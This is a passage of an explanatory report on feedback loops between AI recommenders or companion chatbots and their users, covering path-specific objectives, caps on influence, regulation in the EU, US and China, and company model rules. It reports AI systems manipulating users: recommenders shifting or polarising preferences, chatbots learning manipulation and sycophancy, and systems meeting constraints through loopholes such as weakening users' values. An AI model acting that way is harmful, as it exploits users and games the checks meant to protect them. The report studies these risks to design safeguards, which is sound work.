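Even without a penalty for changing its users' preferences, a system might leave them alone if changing them earned it no reward. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) describe a way to arrange this in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call a part of the system's surroundings, such as political beliefs, "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. They then train the system only on the effects its actions have on the reward without going through the delicate part.

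```
recommendation ───────────────────────→ clicks ───→ reward
      │                                    ↑
      └───✕───→ user's preferences ────────┘
```

The cross marks the link that the training calculation ignores. The link still exists in the world, but the system receives no credit for using it. In symbols, the system chooses the action a that maximises the expected value of

U(a, Z(ā))

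where U is the total reward, ā is a default action and Z(ā) is the course the user's preferences would have taken after the default.

In the two-day example, one can freeze the user's preferences at their first-day values. Political clips then appear to earn 0.3 clicks each day and baking clips 0.5, so the feed shows baking. If a family argument has already made the user keen on political clips, the feed will still show them, because it responds to preferences it did not cause.

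Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the same behaviour with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and gets a reward of 10, while the path-specific agent takes the long way round for a reward of 1. But if the person is already in the river, the path-specific agent takes the short path.

A recommender penalised for departures from a user's initial preferences has an incentive to keep them from changing, even when the influence comes from friends, as Carroll and colleagues concede. A path-specific recommender has no incentive to preserve or change them.

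The designer can fill in the missing preferences by simulating them under a trusted policy, applying a rule for how preferences usually develop, or holding them fixed. Farquhar and colleagues tried all three in the news simulation by Krueger and colleagues. Each method slowed the drift in users' interests with little loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to the training time. The simulated policy worked slightly better than the other two. Context swapping, which Krueger and colleagues had proposed, slowed drift at first but eventually led to more of it.

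Interests still drifted under every method, and even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulation made users more interested in whatever they saw. Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if its unintended influence is harmless, a condition Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already face influences from many directions. The later experiment on X gives some reason to doubt this, because switching on the algorithm moved people's political views.

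Someone also has to decide what counts as delicate. Farquhar and colleagues protected users' interests but not their loyalty to the service, reasoning that a company may fairly earn loyalty by serving people well. For a companion app, loyalty may be what needs protection.

### Caps on gain and repetition

A cap limits how the running system responds, whatever its training rewarded. In the worked example, each round multiplies a user's extra interest by a + b·g, where a is the share of interest that survives, b is the user's susceptibility to exposure and g is the gain. Interest fades only if

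g < (1 − a)/b

With a = 0.8 and b = 0.3, the limit on the gain is about 0.67, so a regulator might cap the gain at 0.6 for safety. But the limit for a more susceptible user with b = 0.5 is 0.4, so a cap of 0.6 would not protect them.

| User | Limit on the gain | Factor per round at g = 0.6 | Interest after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| b = 0.5 | 0.40 | 1.10 | 6.73 |

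The cap has to be low enough for the most susceptible person it is meant to protect. At a gain of 0.35, both users' interests fade, but the less susceptible user's feed responds only about half as strongly as their own limit would allow. An average over both users would not show the right cap for either.

A company could set a personal cap by measuring b. If it runs the feed at a gain of 0.2, the first user's interest shrinks to 86% of its previous level each round, compared with 92% at a gain of 0.4. Dividing the difference of 0.06 by the 0.2 change in gain gives b = 0.3. This assumes that the company can measure interest separately from exposure and that nothing else changes in the meantime.

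A cap on repetition limits how much of one topic the feed supplies, regardless of the user's interest. Under the earlier limit of 2 units of extra exposure, the first user's interest settled near 3. The more susceptible user's would settle at 2b/(1 − a), or 5, so the damage stays limited even if the regulator has misjudged someone's susceptibility. A repetition cap always leaves some shift in interest, but bounds it. It therefore complements a gain cap, which can stop growth altogether but doesn't protect a user whose limit is below that cap.

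The cap can also apply to the system's model of the user. *PREFER* (2026), which describes a system for writing personalised summaries of reviews, uses an update rule that keeps every learned preference weight above a floor. Since the weights add up to one, a floor of 0.02 on ten weights would stop any single weight from exceeding 0.82. The paper introduces the floor to make a proof work, but a similar rule could stop a feed's model of someone from narrowing to fitness alone, though it would not stop the person's actual interests from narrowing.

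A cap on average exposure can miss harms that fall on a few heavy users. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes work by Singh and colleagues that optimises positive feedback while limiting cumulative exposure to health risks. They use conditional value at risk, the average over the worst cases. Suppose 95 users each spend one hour a month on risky content and five each spend 21 hours. The overall average is 2 hours, but the average for the worst 5% is 21, so a 5-hour limit would catch the problem only if it applied to the average for the worst 5%.

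The effect of a temporary limit may not last. *Regret-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that a recommender may suppress harmful content while a penalty is in force, then reproduce the same cascade once the penalty fades and similar conditions return. In the worked example, capping the gain at 0.5 brings the first user's interest down to 0.36 after 20 rounds, but if the gain then goes back to 1, interest passes its original level within 11 rounds.

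### Limits on the trajectory

All the caps so far treat a person's preferences as a single quantity that can be too high or too low. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) divide preferences into four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values. The layers can conflict, they change over time, and people partly form them by interacting with technology. They therefore propose that the system maximise an estimate of the person's well-being over the whole trajectory, subject to five constraints.

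| Constraint | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between the layers of preference stays below a limit |
| Reflective endorsement | The person does not later regret the trajectory beyond a limit |
| Bounded influence | Preferences stay within a total distance of a baseline, and within a maximum distance at each step |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors in the beliefs that shape preferences do not grow, on average |
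| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less certain the system is of what the person wants, the more it keeps their options open |

The formula for inner coherence adds up conflict over time:

J_coh(τ) = Σ γᵗ · D_coh(θ(t), s(t)) ≤ ε_coh

The sum runs from t = 0 to the end of the trajectory τ at time T. θ(t) is the person's preferences in all their layers, s(t) is the situation together with the person's beliefs about it, and D_coh measures how far the layers disagree about what to do. The discount factor γ can give less weight to later conflict, and ε_coh is the limit on the sum. Suppose that every evening someone's impulses favour opening an app with a probability of 90%, and their values favour it with a probability of 30%. If D_coh is simply the difference, each evening adds 0.6 when γ is 1. Five evenings add up to 3, which exceeds a limit of 2 although each evening alone is well below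 it.

Reflective endorsement looks back from the end:

J_refl(τ) = D_refl(τ; θ(T)) ≤ ε_refl

D_refl is high if the person, given their preferences at time T, would rather have followed another readily available trajectory.

Each constraint has a loophole. A system can reduce inner conflict by weakening someone's values until they agree with the impulses, because the formula counts disagreement regardless of which layer changes. Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as the final-reward objective, because the feed passes once Bob is convinced and approves.

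Bounded influence is meant to close such loopholes. If Bob counts as 0 when unconvinced and 1 when convinced, and the baseline is his life without the system, he is at a distance of 1 from the baseline in nine of the ten rounds. His total of 9 would break a limit of 3. That limit would still let the system keep him convinced for three rounds, unless the maximum per step were below 1. The result also depends on the baseline, and Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that no single baseline suits every case. For education, they suggest comparing the system with a human tutor. A baseline of no intervention would limit how much the system could help someone overcome an existing addiction.

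Most of what the framework requires remains unmeasured. Kanwal and Tran do not specify how to separate the layers, how to measure conflict, regret or distance, where to set the limits, or how to estimate errors in belief. They give no formula for empowerment and report no experiment. The person's preferences and beliefs are also hidden, and asking about them is itself an interaction that can change them. Two of the formulas apply to the trajectory that actually occurs, so a system can comply with them only by forecasting where its user will end up.

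A further question is whether the limits should ever change. In *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) propose a fixed outer boundary of legal and safety rules, within which the system keeps revising its ethical preferences as people and circumstances change. In their example, a monitoring drone must always obey aviation law but may adjust how it balances data quality against disturbance to wildlife. This division seems sensible, but it could fail in a loop with one user. If the system relaxed the limit on influence whenever its user stopped objecting, its influence on the user could end up loosening that limit. The limit on induced shift therefore belongs in the fixed boundary, or at least somewhere that feedback from the person it protects cannot change it.

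### Equal impact across a population

Even if every user's trajectory stays within its limits, the system may still serve some people far worse than others. Zhou, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Closed-Loop View of the Regulation of AI*, take two ideas from civil-rights law and place them in the loop. Equal treatment concerns one pass: the system gives everyone the same information, and each person's outcome is the same. Equal impact concerns the long run. If y_i(j) is the outcome for user i in round j, then

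[y_i(0) + y_i(1) + … + y_i(k)] / (k + 1) → r_i as k grows

The long-run average r_i must exist, must not depend on the initial state of the user or the system, and must be the same for all users. A weaker version requires the average to be the same only among users who are alike in attributes that the law does not protect, such as income.

The requirement about starting points already rules out some of the loops in earlier sections. The opinion model of De Pasquale and colleagues fails it, because a small difference at the start determines which extreme a user ends up at. The loop in the worked example with a gain below everyone's limit meets the requirement, since extra interest fades to zero whatever level it starts at.

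Zhou and colleagues give conditions under which a loop's long-run averages do not depend on where it starts. They represent the loop's possible states as points and the possible moves between them as arrows. If a path of arrows leads from every state to every other, the loop has a stable long-run pattern. If every state can also be reached from every other in the same number of steps, the loop settles into that pattern from any starting point. These conditions make each user's average predictable, but only the loop's design can make the averages equal.

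Integral control, a common technique in control engineering, can undo the guarantee. It corrects for accumulated past error, as a thermostat would if it heated more strongly the longer a room had been too cold. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work showing that integral control of a large group can make individuals' long-run outcomes depend on their starting conditions. A regulator who checked only the total might not notice this dependence.

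The main example is lending. Suppose a lender offers $50,000 to anyone who has never defaulted and nothing to anyone else. This rule treats everyone equally, but people in a group with lower incomes will default more often on a loan of that size and then be shut out. Limiting loans to three times a person's salary treats people differently, but it may allow the same group to repay, build a credit history and eventually do as well as others.

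The paper simulates a related scheme with 1,000 households at a time, using US census data on the incomes of Black, white and Asian households from 2002 to 2020. Every household receives a mortgage offer in the first two years. After that, the lender retrains a scorecard each year on past defaults and on whether income is above $15,000, and offers a mortgage of 3.5 times income to each household that passes. In five runs, the average default rates of the three groups fell towards a similar level.

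This shows that default rates can converge, but access to credit may still be unequal. In Zhou and colleagues' sample scorecard, an income above $15,000 adds 5.77 points, a lower income adds none, and past defaults only subtract points. The cut-off is 0.4, so no household with an income of $15,000 or less could pass, and people who receive no loan cannot default on one. If the outcome y were access to credit instead of repayment, the same scheme might fail the test.

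### Does the safeguard require the means of manipulation?

Several of these constraints limit how far a system shifts people, which requires predicting what would shift them, and the same predictions could guide a system that shifts them on purpose. In 2022 simulations, Carroll and colleagues used the same learned model to train the penalised recommender and an unpenalised one, whose objectives differed by two terms. The unpenalised recommender moved simulated users so far that the items they chose scored −1.24 by their initial preferences. The gain cap has a similar problem, because a company that sets personal caps by measuring each user's susceptibility also learns which users are most susceptible.

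In their 2024 paper on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues reply that ignoring the problem does more harm than good. Systems that interact with people will influence them whether or not anyone models that influence, and a company that wants a particular effect can simply reward the system for producing it. The recommender trained by Kasirzadeh and Evans supports this reply, since it learned to polarise its simulated users without a purpose-built model of their opinions. Chee and colleagues' proof also supports it, by showing that a harm penalty can have no effect if the system treats users' tastes as fixed.

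The reply is convincing for a company that already optimises for long-term engagement, since it has probably found much of what works. It is weaker elsewhere, because Carroll and colleagues are defending a theoretical framework, which gives nobody a new ability to influence a particular person, while a trained simulator of a platform's own users might. A safeguard also needs more accuracy than a manipulator does, because it has to predict the effect on everyone it protects, including those who respond in unusual ways. A manipulator needs only one method that works on some people.

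It may be better to choose constraints that require less information. Withholding a signal requires no model of the user, and a repetition cap requires only a record of what the feed has shown. A gain cap for the whole population requires an estimate of how susceptible the most susceptible people are, which researchers could get by studying volunteers, without the platform scoring each user. The frozen version of the path-specific objective requires an estimate of current preferences but no forecast, and in the simulation by Farquhar and colleagues it reduced drift nearly as well as the version that simulated a trusted policy.

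If a detailed model of the user is unavoidable, it matters who holds it. *Code as Agent Harness* describes systems that store what they know about a user as editable records, and others that let users correct the reason given for a recommendation. This lets people see part of what the system could use against them, but not how the system would use it. An outside auditor could also hold the forecasting model and test new versions of a feed against it, so that the team that trains the feed never optimises against the model directly. But the auditor would need the platform's logs to build the model, and the platform would still have those logs.

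## Which rules apply to these loops now?

No law discussed here sets a numerical limit on gain or on shifts in a person's preferences. The rules in force mostly require companies to assess risks, disclose facts or offer an alternative, and many of the more specific design rules are still proposals. The table groups the main rules by what they constrain.

| Rule | What it constrains | Status in December 2026 |
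|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | Risks from the design of very large platforms | In force, with no final decision yet on feed design |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 38 | Use of personal profiles in feeds | In force |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Features that encourage compulsive use | Proposed November 11, 2026 |
| EU KIDS Act | Feeds, companions and chatbots open to minors | Proposed September 17, 2026 |
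| China's measures on human-like AI services | Design goals, long sessions and dependence | In force since July 15, 2026 |
| New York and California companion laws | Disclosure, breaks and responses to suicidal thoughts | In force since November 2025 and January 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Harmful manipulation by any AI system | In force since February 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 15(4) | Biased outputs that return as inputs | Adopted, but postponed to December 2027 or later |
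| California's SB 976 | Personalised feeds for minors | Feed rules in force, age checks due in 2027 |
| New York's SAFE for Kids Act | Personalised feeds for minors | Signed in June 2024, with details left to the attorney general |
| OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution | How a model treats its users | Company rules, not law |

### Feeds under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms, and its strictest duties apply to those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these platforms to assess the "systemic risks" that arise from the design, functioning and use of their services, including risks to physical and mental wellbeing, and to consider how their recommender systems influence those risks. Article 35 requires them to respond with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. Each platform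 makes the first assessment itself, but the European Commission, which enforces these duties, can find it inadequate.

Article 38 is more concrete and requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling. Bernard (2024), in *Considering New York's Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation for Kids Act*, notes that major services already have such feeds in Europe for this reason. When a user chooses one, their personal history no longer determines what they see next. But the loop across the whole population can continue. For example, a feed that ranks videos by their popularity in a country still responds to what everyone watches, so a video's early lead can still grow.

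### From addictive design to rabbit holes

In 2026 the Commission applied Articles 34 and 35 to the design of feeds three times. Each time it issued preliminary findings that set out its objections, and the company could then inspect the file and reply. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The first case, on February 6, concerned TikTok. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender system as addictive features. The Commission objected that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It considered the screen-time tools too easy to dismiss and thought the parental controls required too much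 time and skill. It thought TikTok should, for example, disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommender.

The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) said that optional controls might not be enough. It put TikTok's 2025 turnover at more than €30 billion, so the maximum fine would be at least €1.8 billion. According to Computer Weekly, TikTok said that the findings gave a "categorically false and entirely meritless" picture of the platform and that it would challenge them by every available means.

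On July 10 the Commission made similar preliminary findings against Meta. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), Meta had disregarded information about minors' use at night and how optimising formats such as reels and stories could lead to excessive use. Teenagers could easily dismiss even the time-management tools that Meta had turned on for them by default. The Commission wanted Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and make its recommender less oriented towards engagement. A Meta spokesperson told Politico that the findings did not properly account for the company's steps to protect teenagers, such as the special accounts that Instagram introduced for them in 2024 (Radio Svoboda's *Єврокомісія попередньо встановила, що соцмережі Meta «викликають звикання» й порушують закони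 ЄС*).

The third case, on November 6, also concerned TikTok, this time over rabbit holes. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a reinforcing loop in which the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. The Commission considers this harmful when the content concerns, for example, sadness, isolation or body image. According to press release extracts in StartupCafe's *Fenomenul „rabbit hole” pe TikTok*, TikTok's recommender treats repeated viewing of weight-loss videos as a sign of interest and recommends more of them.

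The Commission found that TikTok's existing measures to vary its recommendations did not sufficiently reduce repetition. It also found that the feed prioritized viewing time over a user's stated wish to see less of something, so the "not interested" button might have little effect. Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful 'rabbit hole' recommendations* lists possible remedies, including giving more weight to explicit preferences, no longer using viewing time to choose content, and testing the algorithm regularly. TikTok told Reuters that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and that users already had direct control over what they see (Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*).

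### A harmful sequence of permitted videos

Autoplay and infinite scroll can keep someone watching even if the feed chooses its videos at random. Such features are part of the actuator, and most of the specific remedies in February and July concern them. The November finding concerns the sensor (which responses the feed records) and the gain (how strongly those responses affect the next recommendation).

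Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains that cumulative exposure may cause harm even when every video complies with the platform's rules. Under Isola's reading of Articles 34 and 35, other very large platforms with similar feeds must also assess how a first video can lead to a harmful sequence, and whether their safeguards interrupt it.

TikTok had acknowledged this risk before the finding. In its 2025 risk report, it uses the term "Concentrated Content" for repeated material on the same theme and accepts that this may harm wellbeing without breaking any rule. But TikTok rated the risk only as part of a broad category, "Online Engagement Risks", which also includes extended use and social comparison. It rated the category medium-high before safeguards and medium after them. Isola found little information on how often similar videos follow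 a first viewing, whether they become more extreme or whether they prolong use.

A more basic problem is that the report's evidence for the lower rating does not measure the effect of TikTok's main safeguard. That safeguard, which TikTok calls dispersion, breaks up runs of similar videos that are individually acceptable, but TikTok does not state how many it tolerates. To support the medium rating, it cites its removals of videos that violate its policies on self-harm and dangerous challenges. As Isola points out, those removals do not show whether someone still receives a fifth permitted video on the same theme.

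Removing viewing time from the inputs would be a substantial change. After their initial searches, the automated accounts used by Kaplan and colleagues gave the feed little else to respond to. But likes, comments and searches can provide some of the same information. Explicit preferences are also a limited safeguard, because a person with an eating disorder may sincerely ask for more weight-loss videos. A feed that follows that request still needs a limit on repetition.

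### Is the law specific enough?

The DSA includes a duty to reduce systemic risks, but it does not define addictive design or mention infinite scroll, autoplay or viewing time. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), written after the findings against Meta, argues that those findings therefore have a weak legal basis. Under the EU's principle of legality, an authority may punish a company only under a rule clear enough that the company could have known what the rule required.

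According to the article, the Commission could have closed this gap. Article 35(3) lets it publish guidelines on particular risks after a public consultation. It has used a similar power to protect minors but has not issued guidelines on addictive design. On the article's reading, the findings are partly an opening move in negotiations, because a company may prefer offering a redesign to spending years in court.

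The November case is somewhat stronger on this point. The DSA expressly requires platforms to consider their recommender systems, and TikTok had identified repeated exposure as a risk in its own report, so the company can hardly argue that the concern was unforeseeable. It can still argue that the law did not require it to stop using viewing time. The Commission can reply that a law listing forbidden features would soon be out of date, and that the remedies it named are examples.

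A final answer may take years. The Commission reached a decision in its case against X about 17 months after the corresponding preliminary findings. At the same pace, decisions would come in July 2027 on TikTok's addictive design, in December 2027 on Meta and in April 2028 on TikTok's rabbit holes, not counting any appeals. A separate investigation into rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram continues.

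### Off-switches and safe defaults

The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on November 11, 2026, would name specific features. It is a consumer-protection law that would apply to streaming services, games, shops and fitness apps as well as social media. Article 17(1) would let adults switch off four kinds of feature, as Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026) explains:

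- automatic play, or continuous content without regular stopping points
- notifications that have nothing to do with the user's own activity
- rewards for using the service at set times or more often
- features that simulate personal relationships

The right would apply where a company intends its design to encourage compulsive or excessive use, or could reasonably foresee that it would. The proposal does not define "compulsive" or "excessive". According to the National Law Review, a company's own data may settle whether the effect was foreseeable, because a company that tested and refined a feature to increase time spent could hardly claim otherwise. Records of A/B tests could then become evidence against the company. An authority would not also have to show that the feature was likely to distort an average consumer's decision.

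Personalised recommendation is not one of the four features. A viewer could stop the next video from playing automatically, but this right would not change how strongly the choice of that video depends on the last one. The fourth feature, however, is central to companion apps, since many of their users came for a simulated relationship.

Several members of the European Parliament object that an off-switch wrongly puts the burden on users. Kathleen Van Brempt said that hiding one in the settings once again makes users responsible, even though the apps' design undermines their ability to choose. Her Social Democratic group wants non-personalised recommendations by default, and addictive features only after explicit consent. Kim van Sparrentak of the Greens called the opt-out a "historic mistake". Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen defended it as proportionate, arguing that capturing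 attention is part of companies' business and that many consumers want these features (The Brussels Times). The Commission had considered disabling addictive features by default, according to an account of its plans in early 2025 on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's site.

Under either rule, an adult could end up with autoplay on or off. The rules differ in what happens to people who never open the settings, and in when everyone else decides. An off-switch takes a single action, whereas steering a feed by behaviour, as Shirali's listener had to, takes many refusals. But the user has to find and press the switch while the service is already holding their attention. If the features are off by default, the user decides before being influenced by them. That favours the safe default, though a company could still design the consent request so that nearly everyone accepts.

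In July the Commission told Meta to consider turning autoplay and infinite scroll off by default, but in November it proposed a law that would require only an off-switch for adults. The two positions can be reconciled, because the DSA cases concern specific risks on very large platforms, while the new law would cover services of every size. Even so, Meta could now argue that the Commission considers an off-switch sufficient for adults.

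### The proposed KIDS Act

The Commission's proposed KIDS Act (Keeping Internet Digital Spaces Accountable and Trustworthy) of September 17, 2026, would prevent children under 15 from holding independent accounts on social networks and video platforms with certain risky functions. According to the National Law Review's *EU KIDS Act*, it would also require feeds open to minors to turn off engagement-based signals by default and offer an option without profiling, and it would ban autoplay for minors. The KIDS Act would take priority where it overlaps with the Digital Fairness Act (techUK's *The Digital Fairness Act*).

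Whether the age limit applies to a platform depends partly on its feedback loops. Mondaq's *The EU's KIDS Act* lists recommender systems based on profiling, infinite scroll, notifications designed to bring users back, live broadcasting and contact from strangers among the risky functions. A platform that removed every listed function could, in principle, avoid the limit.

Some of these ideas already exist as non-binding guidance. The Commission's guidelines on minors advise platforms to put children's explicit signals ahead of behavioural ones and to turn off streaks, autoplay and push notifications by default (Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*). The new law would make such advice legally binding and require the largest platforms to prove compliance through independent audits (the National Law Review's *The EU KIDS Act*).

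Article 14 would regulate AI companions and general chatbots. *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) describes a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed them, promises always to be there, and encourages them to come back and talk when they feel misunderstood. Each message can look harmless alone, but over months they may lead the child to rely on the companion instead of other people. Article 14 would therefore require providers to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies".

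It is hard to tell dependence from ordinary attachment before the product has any users. A child may return to the same chatbot for comfort without harm. For Roeingh, the grey area begins when the chatbot seems upset that the child is leaving, presents itself as irreplaceable or draws the child away from people. The same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. Providers would have to test for such risks before release, and all except small companies would have to keep monitoring for them afterwards.

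Article 14 would also, by default, bar a chatbot from using information from a minor's earlier conversations in later ones. This would interrupt the feedback loop that runs through a stored profile. The article makes an exception for safety, because a chatbot without a record of the suicidal thoughts a child expressed the previous evening may misinterpret the next conversation. To use the exception, a provider would have to retain some information and decide when safety justifies using it.

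Two other loops would remain. The chatbot would still adapt within a conversation, and Roeingh notes that Article 14 does not expressly address how companies train their models. A company could turn off a child's memory profile and still give the child a chatbot that had learned from other users' ratings to flatter. The general duty to avoid emotional dependence might cover this flattery, but the company would probably have to notice it first.

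### Companions in China and the United States

China's measures on human-like AI services, in force since July 15, 2026, protect adults as well as children. They prohibit certain design goals; a December 2025 draft named replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology and inducing dependence. The measures also require providers to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and to act when a user shows signs of dependence.

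A rule about goals misses cases like the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained, which became manipulative without anyone setting that as a goal. The duty to respond to dependence covers such cases because it concerns the user's condition, whatever the designer intended. Like a personal cap on gain, it also requires the provider to learn which users are most susceptible.

American states have mostly started with disclosure and crisis response. New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, requires a notice that the user is not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a reminder every three hours to take a break if the operator knows the user is a minor. Both laws require procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. California and New Jersey have recently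 enacted further laws to protect children from the dangers of chatbots and companions, according to Legal 500's *Smiling Faces And Safer Online Spaces* (2026).

Timed reminders apply to long sessions, so they can miss loops that develop slowly over many shorter ones. Someone who talks to an AI companion for 90 minutes every night spends 45 hours a month with it without reaching the two-hour or three-hour mark. Of these rules, only China's duty to act on signs of dependence targets this kind of pattern.

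### Two articles of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to their risks and bans some practices outright. Article 5(1)(a) bans systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort someone's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs the person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban has applied since February 2, 2025.

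The distortion may be either the system's "objective" or its "effect", and a recital explains that the company need not have intended the harm. That partly answers the problem of intention in earlier accounts of manipulation, but the word "purposefully" is still open to dispute when a system has learned a technique that nobody designed. A test about decisions is also hard to apply to slow loops, because a companion may increase someone's isolation through hundreds of replies without any single decision that a lawyer could point to.

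Article 5(1)(b) prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation where this distorts behaviour and causes significant harm. Loneliness is not on the list, so an app that sends affectionate messages at midnight to a lonely but otherwise secure adult might fall outside it. Roeingh observes that the AI Act's drafters did not have relationships with conversational AI in mind.

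Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act explicitly covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. It requires developers to eliminate or reduce the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and to address any such loops with suitable safeguards.

This is a narrower idea than a loop between a system and its user. It fits the hiring and lending loops described earlier, and both employment and credit scoring are on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Ordinary video feeds and companion apps are not on that list, and even if they were, the article concerns bias in the data, not changes in the user.

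The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### Feed laws and free speech in the United States

New York and California regulate the personal loop more directly than the DSA does. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, signed in June 2024, prohibits "addictive feeds" for people under 18 unless a parent consents. Mondaq's *New York Adopts Legislation To Protect Kids' Privacy* quotes the definition, which covers feeds that select or rank users' posts "based, in whole or in part, on information associated with the user" or their device, with some exceptions. The definition doesn't require proof that a feed is addictive. In effect, the law sets the gain on personal data to zero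 for minors, but still allows chronological feeds, simple searches and rankings that are the same for everyone.

California's SB 976 uses a similar definition. Its feed rules took effect on February 1, 2025, for users a company knows are minors. From 2027, a company will need parental consent to provide such a feed unless it has reasonably determined that the user is an adult, according to Mondaq's *California Attorney General Seeks Public Comment On New Legislation To Protect Minors*.

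The main legal objection comes from the First Amendment, which restricts the government's power to regulate speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's curation of posts as editorial judgement, comparable to a newspaper's choice of articles. If a personalised feed is the company's speech, a ban on personalisation restricts that speech. Courts have consistently rejected design duties for companies that carry other people's speech, according to Mondaq's *Wave Of Federal "Online Safety" Legislation Hits Congress*. The article comes from a law firm that brought many of these cases, so it is partly an advocate's account.

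A law could avoid the objection by leaving the ranking alone. In *KOSA's Path Forward*, Burke, Lee and King (2024) distinguish a product's design features from the algorithm that chooses its content. They argued that Congress should remove personalised recommendation from the features covered by the Kids Online Safety Act, a federal bill, but keep features such as infinite scroll. The law could then add friction without affecting what people can find or say. This might survive in court, but it would regulate only the features through which the system acts on users, and the company would still decide how strongly the system responds to their behaviour.

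In a footnote in *Moody*, the Supreme Court said that it was not considering feeds that respond solely to how users act online, without regard to independent standards for content. Such a feed may express no view of the company's own. A company's claim that its product is editorial speech may therefore be weaker the more closely the product resembles a pure feedback loop. The company can reply, however, that most feeds combine users' responses with the company's own content rules.

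The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, declined in September 2025 to block SB 976's feed restrictions as a whole. It reasoned that whether a personalised feed is expressive depends on the facts of that feed. The ruling still allows individual companies to bring their own challenges.

Lawsuits for damages are another route. Verfassungsblog's *Towards a Legal Concept of Digital Well-Being* (2026) reports that on March 25, 2026, a US jury held Meta and YouTube liable for addictive features. Such a verdict sets damages for past harm but does not specify how a feed must work in future.

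### What AI companies require of their own models

OpenAI and Anthropic have written rules about engagement and dependence that apply to users of any age. In October 2025, OpenAI added a passage on respecting users' real-world ties to its Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. The passage tells models not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including human agency and care, and retired much of the detailed guidance on style.

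According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of what that is. This resembles the Commission's demand that TikTok give explicit preferences more weight, and it has a similar weakness, because a lonely user may instruct a chatbot to act as their only friend. The values of care and human agency would then have to limit how far the model follows the instruction.

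Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says that Claude should not be sycophantic or encourage engagement or reliance that does not serve the person's real interests. Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, so that people return because it adds something to their lives. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for working code may not want to learn to write it.

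This is the endorsement test from the philosophical debate, written as an instruction to a model. It allows useful dependence that a simple limit on hours would penalise. But it keeps the test's main weakness, which is that months of confiding in Claude may themselves produce the endorsement.

Both documents mainly govern how a model behaves, and a company can revise them whenever it likes. They have less influence on the loop through product decisions, such as OpenAI's choice to release the sycophantic GPT-4o after a favourable A/B test. A rule against encouraging reliance would constrain that loop only if it also applied to the people who choose which version to release, for example by forbidding them to count more frequent use as a success in itself.

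## How can a feedback loop be evaluated?

Most tests of AI systems use a fixed list of inputs. A tester sends prompts to a chatbot, or user profiles to a recommender, and scores the outputs. This removes the feedback loop, because the next input does not depend on the last output. The tester learns how the system responds to prompts written in advance, but not how it would respond to the prompts that its own earlier answers would have led a user to write.

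*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) points out that some behaviour becomes worrying only when repeated, and some appears only after several turns. *Position* (2026), which calls for language models that serve users' well-being, adds that single-session tests tend to miss delayed harms such as regret and a loss of confidence in one's abilities.

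Single outputs can still be informative. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark built from real chatbot conversations, continued 90 conversations for three more exchanges and found that a violation in the opening turn predicted later ones. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), average scores for separate turns closely tracked scores for whole conversations. But those turns came from completed conversations, so only the scoring was turn by turn. Both results also concern only the chatbot's behaviour, and a loop can change the user even when that behaviour stays constant.

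### From a design feature to a hypothesis

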